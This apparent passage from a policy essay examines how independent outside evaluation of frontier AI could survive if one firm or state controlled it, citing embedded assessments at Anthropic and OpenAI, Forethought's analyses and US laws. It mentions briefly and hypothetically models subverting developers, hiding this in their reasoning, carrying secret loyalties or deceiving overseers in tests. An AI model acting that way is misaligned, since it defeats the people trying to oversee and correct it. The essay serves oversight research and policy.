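Anthropic weakened its promise to wait but also promised to publish more. It now issues a Risk Report every three to six months, which must also cover unreleased models that pose significant additional risks. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, although the company's oversight trust has been able to request a review since April. A developer can therefore become more open despite race pressure, and having plenty of time does not guarantee openness.

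Competition does not rule out delays either. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had raised its safety standards for the next generation of models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company postponed the start of training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei called the delays costly, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

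Six weeks is still far less than the months a lone developer could set aside for testing. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses newly trained models for research on future ones. Outsiders could test a model during that time only if Anthropic gave them access, and two weeks would also be too short for most thorough evaluations.

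### Forethought's case against a single Western project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen if the United States and its allies merged their leading AI projects into one. It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power. Forethought calls the analysis a rough note and stresses how uncertain it is.

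A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but China would still be a rival. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen that lead and leave more time for safety work. Forethought thinks China would more likely respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the model's weights. Slowing down at a crucial moment might also be politically harder if beating China had been a reason for the merger.

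In the racing model, when every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% risk of disaster. The result is the same if the second team is in another country, so a lone developer would need a long lead, and confidence in that lead, before it tested for as long as its supporters expect.

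On security, Forethought expects a single project to have fewer systems to defend and better government protection. But it would be a more valuable target, and a very large project might have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller ones. In the earlier example, the lone developer's annual risk of theft could rise from 5% to almost 19% before it exceeded the combined risk from four separate developers.

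In its discussion of power, Forethought argues that with one project, fewer people outside it would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Forethought is especially worried about secret loyalties, where someone inside the project trains a model to covertly serve a particular person or group. Rival developers with similar expertise would have a better chance of noticing this.

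Competition may encourage companies to examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible, which Forethought calls a race to the top. Anthropic says it follows this strategy. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as better practices, and that even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate.

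Forethought lists several ways its conclusion could be wrong. The government might be able to secure one project but not several, regulation might fail to slow the race among Western companies, and China might be unable to speed up. It also puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment at under 10%, lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher could reasonably care more about ending the race than about concentrated power. But that person also has more reason to want independent testers, because a missed flaw would be more likely to cause a catastrophe.

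Forethought thinks a project's design matters more than whether there is one project or several. For example, it suggests a central project that would do only the initial training and the safety tests. The project would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Those companies could also examine the models and might notice flaws the central project had missed. They would be less able to assess the project's best model, because the project could keep it to itself.

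### Keeping a model secure while outsiders test it

Supporters of concentration might reply that outside testers would undo its security advantage, since any of them might be a thief. To manage that risk, Hurel and colleagues set out a matrix of six kinds of access, from ordinary queries to inspection of the model's internals and training data. They rate the security risks of each kind and match them with controls, such as giving testers no more access than they need. The ratings are workshop participants' judgements, not measurements, but a developer could use them to refuse one dangerous kind of access without refusing all testing.

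A single project with excellent security could also have evaluators work on its premises, so that the weights never leave. In that respect, it could host outsiders more safely than several weakly protected firms could.

Outside researchers can also correct mistakes in how the holder controls access. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that limiting access can therefore seem reasonable. But he argues that "Safety is error correction", which requires many capable people who can openly challenge assumptions. He recalls an Anthropic policy that allowed its product to silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing models. A safety tester who triggered such a filter might have unknowingly reported a misleading result. Anthropic reversed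 the policy after researchers objected.

### A joint project with several inspectors

A single developer could still have several testers. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* makes the case for considering a single project run by several governments, and includes a draft treaty in plain English. It is part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which Forethought describes as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

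One model for such a project is Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. On Forethought's podcast, the researcher Rose Hadshar discusses how governments could similarly treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. She also discusses which voting rules might make a US-led coalition workable.

To inspect the model, each member government could send its own testers, who would have full access to it, choose their own methods and report to their own government. The project couldn't dismiss them, and no member could keep a result from the others. Before any release, the members would compare their findings and vote.

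The voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose five governments judge a model independently, with the same random errors as in the example of the unilateralist's curse. A harmful model has a value of −1 and a beneficial one +1.

| Rule for release | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of blocking a beneficial model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government can release it | 58% | Less than 0.1% |
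| Any one government can block it | Less than 0.1% | 58% |
| A majority of the five decides | 3% | 3% |

Bostrom and colleagues describe the veto as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. A majority vote releases a harmful model more often than a veto does, but it blocks a beneficial one far less often. Both errors would be more common if the governments tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote would also offer less protection if the United States held most of the votes, because the other members could not stop a release even if they found a flaw.

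A majority should decide only on the release. Any government should still be able to raise an alarm and make the others look at the evidence before they vote.

The member governments of such a project might still agree to classify every result, and citizens of other countries would depend on inspectors they had no part in choosing. Members that relied on the same model for their defence or their economies might also all prefer not to delay it.

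### When concentration would improve detection

Suppose four outside teams each test a model from one of several rival developers for a week, and each team has an independent 10% chance of finding a given flaw. Together they have a 34% chance of finding it. If a sole developer allowed three months of testing, and this raised each team's chance to 30%, one team would be slightly less likely to find the flaw than the four teams that had a week. Two teams would have a 51% chance, and four would have a 76% chance.

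These figures assume that everything the testers find becomes public. If the lone developer admits two teams but suppresses half their findings, outsiders learn of the flaw only about 26% of the time. If the rival firm suppressed nothing, the lone developer would have to release at least two-thirds of its testers' findings to do better.

Having only one frontier developer would improve the detection of flaws if that developer gave several outside teams much more time and deeper access than rival developers do, and couldn't choose only lenient testers or hide what they found. The teams would also need different methods, or they might all miss the same flaws. Without these conditions, the developer could use its extra time for more internal testing and leave outsiders knowing less than they do now.

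A lone developer would also need a lead long enough to let it wait for testing without being overtaken. Otherwise it could be in as much of a hurry as today's firms, and outsiders would have no comparable model to study.

Forethought warns that a single project could later abandon its checks and balances more easily than a company could ignore its competitors, because the project's survival wouldn't depend on those checks. An early promise to admit outside testers would be just as easy to abandon. The testers would need a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw on its own, and they would need it before the project became powerful enough to refuse.

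## Arrangements for keeping several testers when control is concentrated

Most outside testers today work under agreements that developers signed voluntarily, and developers can withdraw their access. Some governments have begun to write outside evaluation into law. Five questions help to judge how well an arrangement would hold up if one firm or state controlled frontier AI: who picks the testers, who pays them, what they can see, whether they can publish bad news, and whether that firm or state can end their work.

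### Embedded assessments at Anthropic

METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 and found new weaknesses. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The two organisations made only tentative plans for a follow-up, and METR's public report describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a problem.

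In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would host an outside team on an ongoing basis, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive material and third parties' confidential information from the team's reports, but it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft signalled general support.

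Accenture and METR have since taken on different roles at Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture to test its safeguards from inside the company. METR, which takes no payment, examined how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. METR's November report led some people in the field to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both organisations depend on Anthropic's consent and would lose access if they upset the company, but Accenture would also lose a paying client.

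### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI ran a pilot from 21 July to 11 August in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't checked the fixes.

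OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators weren't allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers couldn't tell whether anything had been removed, including bad findings.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro, the company said these assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

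Apollo will check four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. METR will examine one large training run and has preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring again.

The table compares three of the OpenAI arrangements with what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

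| Arrangement | Duration | Contact with staff | What the developer may remove | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research, July–August | Three weeks | Some technical staff | Sensitive information, without saying so | A broad summary |
| Apollo Research | Four months | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports, which can explain how redactions affect the conclusions |
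| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | None listed in its published terms | Intellectual property and other non-public information | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Recommendation of Charnock and colleagues | Continuous | The same as for comparable internal staff | Narrowly defined sensitive information, and the report says if a redaction matters | A detailed report at least every quarter |

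Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* answers four of the five questions clearly, but it doesn't mention whether OpenAI can end the pilot early. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace. The team will see a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, including their full written reasoning. It will also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and safety case documents. If the team asks for more, OpenAI decides whether to provide it, and Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

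The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would matter far more under concentrated control. A firm or state without rivals could keep its best model off the market for years, and a tester bound by the ban could publish nothing about it in that time. OpenAI could not hide such a finding completely, because Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee is part of the organisation being assessed.

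Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also limits what Apollo can see. It covers only specified claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

The four assessors of OpenAI's models each have a different task, so they don't provide four independent chances to catch the same flaw. Apollo and METR overlap most, since both will look for signs of misalignment in training. In other areas, only one outside assessor, or none, may be in a position to find a flaw.

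### Whether this is employee-like access

Critics say OpenAI has given much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

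OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and they can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

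The critics are right about the promise itself. Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. The work still has value because the assessors will see training records and unreleased models that outsiders rarely see. But an employee with a concern has to go through OpenAI to reach the assessors, so the arrangement is weakest when only staff know about a problem.

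Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant access by default and give the evaluator a specific reason for each refusal. They also recommend that a named senior employee be accountable for the company's response, that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board, and that the company publish which recommendations it will follow. Transluce can take concerns to the board committee, so OpenAI's terms come closer to the recommendations on escalation than on duration or staff contact.

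Evaluators with continuous access may come to share the views of a developer's staff after working alongside them for years. Charnock and colleagues suggest having the evaluators' off-site colleagues review the findings periodically. They also describe rotating evaluators as a safeguard, but rotation requires more qualified people than the field has.

Developers fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Banking supervision addresses a similar risk by barring some senior examiners, for a year, from taking paid work at the banks they examined. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator under strong enough restrictions could pose less risk than an employee who is free to join a rival. If only one firm had frontier models, this reason for secrecy would be much weaker, because no close rival could benefit. Theft by criminals or a foreign state would remain a danger.

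### What the law requires

Illinois and California both passed laws on outside evaluation in 2026, but only Illinois made it compulsory for developers. Such frontier AI laws often rely on independent verification organisations, bodies that a public authority recognises as competent to assess AI systems. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compare the American laws and bills in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They work for organisations in the evaluation field, which stands to gain from compulsory assessments.

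| Instrument | Status | Must developers have an outside evaluation? | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers need an annual audit from 2028 | A competent, financially independent auditor hired by the developer |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Applies to companies that have signed it | Yes, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators |
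| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Yes, if it passes, every six months for very large frontier developers | Organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | No | Evaluators that the state has recognised, if a company chooses to hire one |

An auditor in Illinois might find full compliance without running a model. Charnock and colleagues quote the law's requirement for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", and that section makes a developer publish a safety framework, which must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The developer also hires the auditor, so it could look for a lenient one, although the auditor can't depend on the developer financially.

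Appendix 3.5 of the EU code requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" carry out model evaluations. It makes exceptions for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, and for a developer that searches for suitable evaluators but can't appoint any. A sole frontier developer could use the first exception by comparing each new model with its own previous one.

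California's law lets evaluators prove their expertise, independence and methods to a state agency, but it doesn't give them access to any model. Connecticut's pilot programme of up to five approved organisations goes a little further, because a company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil cases. That incentive doesn't depend on competition, since a monopolist whose customers couldn't leave might still want protection from lawsuits.

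None of these instruments guarantees several testers. The Illinois law refers to "a third party", so a developer could keep the same one for years. Legislators could easily fix this by requiring two auditors with different methods or a new auditor every few years.

Licensing could make testers more alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that many evaluators share friends, professional networks and ways of thinking about risk with developers' employees, which could produce a "monoculture". If licences go only to people with that background, adding testers will bring in fewer new ideas. Kalkar and colleagues propose judging evaluators by proficiency tests rather than reputation. Where possible, evaluators' routine work would include simulated cases that they couldn't tell from real ones, as in some forensic laboratories. In AI, these cases could be models with planted flaws, which would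 show how often a licensed evaluator misses something and whether different evaluators miss the same things.

### Pooled funding

A developer that pays its own evaluators has power over them, as the factories in Gujarat had over their auditors. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund. One public or non-profit body would decide which evaluators qualify. A separately governed administrator would collect the fees, choose an evaluator for each job and pay it. Neither companies nor evaluators would help run the fund.

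The closest model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors in the United States. Companies must by law pay the fees that fund it, and those that don't face legal action. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms, has less secure funding. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, but the board depends on Meta to keep adding more.

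Two parts of the proposed fund would directly support several testers. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Another account would provide grants for shared methods and for new evaluators.

A voluntary funding pool would do little to restrain a lone holder of frontier AI. If ten firms contribute equally and one leaves over a report, the fund loses a tenth of its income. If the only contributor leaves, the fund loses everything, as Meta's board eventually would if Meta stopped contributing. Compulsory fees solve that problem for a private monopolist, especially if the law makes it pay in advance, but the company could still deny access to an evaluator whose salary is guaranteed. Kalkar and colleagues would let an independent arbitrator settle disputes over information, with decisions that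 bind the company.

### AI Assurance Levels

A law or a fund also has to specify how thorough an assessment must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. They run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit justifies, whereas the three Access Levels described earlier specify what a tester can do with a model.

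OpenAI's pilots are much closer to the bottom of the scale than the top. They last from weeks to months, and the assessors depend on OpenAI for most of their evidence. If one firm or state controlled frontier AI, its auditors would have a greater need for methods that can detect deception, because they couldn't compare its records with a rival's. The nuclear advisers who believed Soviet officials about Chernobyl in 1986 had no such methods.

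### Channels that need no permission from the holder

Employees already have access to the model, so the holder can silence them only by making them afraid to speak. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects frontier developers' employees who manage serious safety risks from punishment for reporting a catastrophic danger. They can report it to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or within the company to a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate it. The law does not list outside evaluators as recipients, which matters because OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed was partly about contact with METR, an outside evaluator. Staff who want this law's protection when they warn someone outside the company have to go to an official, who may lack the expertise to judge the warning.

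Charnock and colleagues want whistleblower protections that let evaluators report serious risks to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer, with exceptions in their confidentiality agreements to allow it. They admit that it may be hard to define which information an evaluator could disclose and that developers would face more legal liability.

Researchers who test a model as ordinary customers need a different kind of protection, because a developer can close their accounts or sue them. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues for a "safe harbour" against both. In cybersecurity, the US agency CISA already recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and promise not to sue. The holder could decline to offer a safe harbour by contract, but a statute would remove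 that choice. Neither would help researchers test a model that the holder never sells to customers.

Governments can inspect each other's projects if they have agreed to do so in advance. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) make unannounced visits to nuclear sites, so they are more likely to see normal operations than a display prepared for them. But the inspected state must accept each inspector by name and can send its own people to accompany them, and inspectors can go only to agreed points within sites the state has declared. A state can also leave the system. North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later, which at least let other countries know that something had changed.

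Undeclared sites would be a harder problem for a similar treaty on AI. Uranium enrichment needs special equipment and material that inspectors can count, but a state could copy an AI model to another building overnight and show inspectors the version with the better record. Inspectors would need access to training logs and computing centres as well as the model. Charnock and colleagues expect that checking any future limits on AI development would need the same kind of internal access.

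### The objection that nobody has to act

An evaluation protects nobody if the holder can ignore its findings. Suppose that each tester independently has a 30% chance of finding a dangerous flaw, and that the holder fixes only 20% of the flaws it hears about. With five testers, at least one finds the flaw 83% of the time, but it gets fixed only 17% of the time. With two testers and a holder that fixes 60% of the flaws it hears about, the flaw gets fixed 31% of the time. Adding testers is a poor use of money if the holder ignores most of what they find.

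Developers have acted on some findings voluntarily. Anthropic fixed one of the problems from METR's March visit in less than 24 hours, and OpenAI says it patched what METR and Redwood Research found. These repairs were presumably less burdensome than retraining or withdrawing a model, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do if the remedy set it back months.

Publication can also create pressure to act, as METR's November report on Anthropic did. The chance of action in the example should therefore rise if more people learn of the finding and fall if the holder can redact it. A firm with no competitors would face less of this pressure.

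The more reliable solution is to give someone the power to stop the holder. American pharmaceutical companies help fund the review of their drugs through fees, but the Food and Drug Administration decides whether to approve them. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar division of labour, in which evaluators report what they find and public authorities decide on any intervention. Their evaluators would retest a system after each correction, and the regulator would see the full report whenever a company had to take corrective action.

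The threshold legislators set for intervention is crucial. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Alarming results about misalignment would mostly fall short of this threshold. For example, a model might deceive its overseers in one test run out of ten, which would be a good reason to delay it but wouldn't prove that a disaster is imminent.

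Another approach is to prohibit the work unless an evaluator is present. American slaughterhouses can't process meat for human consumption unless a federal inspector is there. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a holder couldn't use a new model, even internally, until outside testers had finished evaluating it. Kalkar and colleagues say evaluators should be able to conclude that they had too little evidence to judge. If that conclusion also kept the model out of use, the holder would gain nothing by withholding records.

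Such a rule would make false alarms more disruptive, give a single mistaken tester a great deal of power, and delay models that turned out to be harmless. A legislature could limit these problems by letting any tester trigger a short delay but requiring a second opinion for a longer one.

### If only one firm or one state remained

Some arrangements would lose their value even if they formally continued. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR could write its conclusions without the companies' approval, although each company decided which of its own secrets the report could contain. If one company had refused to take part, readers could have asked why it refused when the other three agreed. If a single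 firm or state controlled frontier AI, its refusal would leave readers with no report and no other developer to compare it with.

The table assumes that each legal arrangement is in force before control becomes concentrated. The state in the last column is the United States.

| Arrangement | If one private firm held every frontier model | If the state held them |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary embedded assessment | Lasts as long as the firm wants it | Lasts as long as the government wants it, probably with cleared testers |
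| Illinois audit | Continues, with an auditor the firm hires | Ends, because an Illinois law can't bind the federal government |
| EU code | Continues while the firm remains a signatory | Of little use, since the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence or national security |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Continues | Doubtful, because the same government would license the testers and own the model |
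| California licensing | Evaluators keep their status, but the firm needn't hire them | The same |
| Pooled funding | Continues if fees are compulsory | Depends on the legislature's budget |
| Protected disclosure by staff | Continues | Continues only through official channels for classified information |
| Legal protection for researchers | Covers any model on sale | Covers nothing if the model is secret |
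| Inspection by other states | Needs the firm's government to agree | Continues until the state leaves the treaty |

A private monopolist could remain under fairly good scrutiny. The best combination would be a legal right of access for at least two evaluators, compulsory fees to fund them, an administrator who chooses them, and protection for staff who talk to them. The parts are needed together because an evaluator with access but no independent income might go easy on the firm, and one with both might still miss what only employees know. The main threat to this combination is that a firm controlling the most valuable technology in the country could lobby to weaken the law, and there would be no rival developers to lobby against it.

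Very few of these arrangements would survive a state takeover. The government would own the model, license and fund the testers, and decide what was secret. A legislature could still insist on its own technical staff, with a budget that the project's managers couldn't cut and a right to see test results without the president's permission. That would at least put the evaluators and the project under different branches of government, though citizens would have to trust both branches.

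Foreign inspectors' continued access would depend on what their government could withhold if they were expelled. A country that supplied the project with chips or electricity could threaten to stop supplying them. A country that only used the finished model would have little to bargain with, and the holder could cut off its access to the model too.
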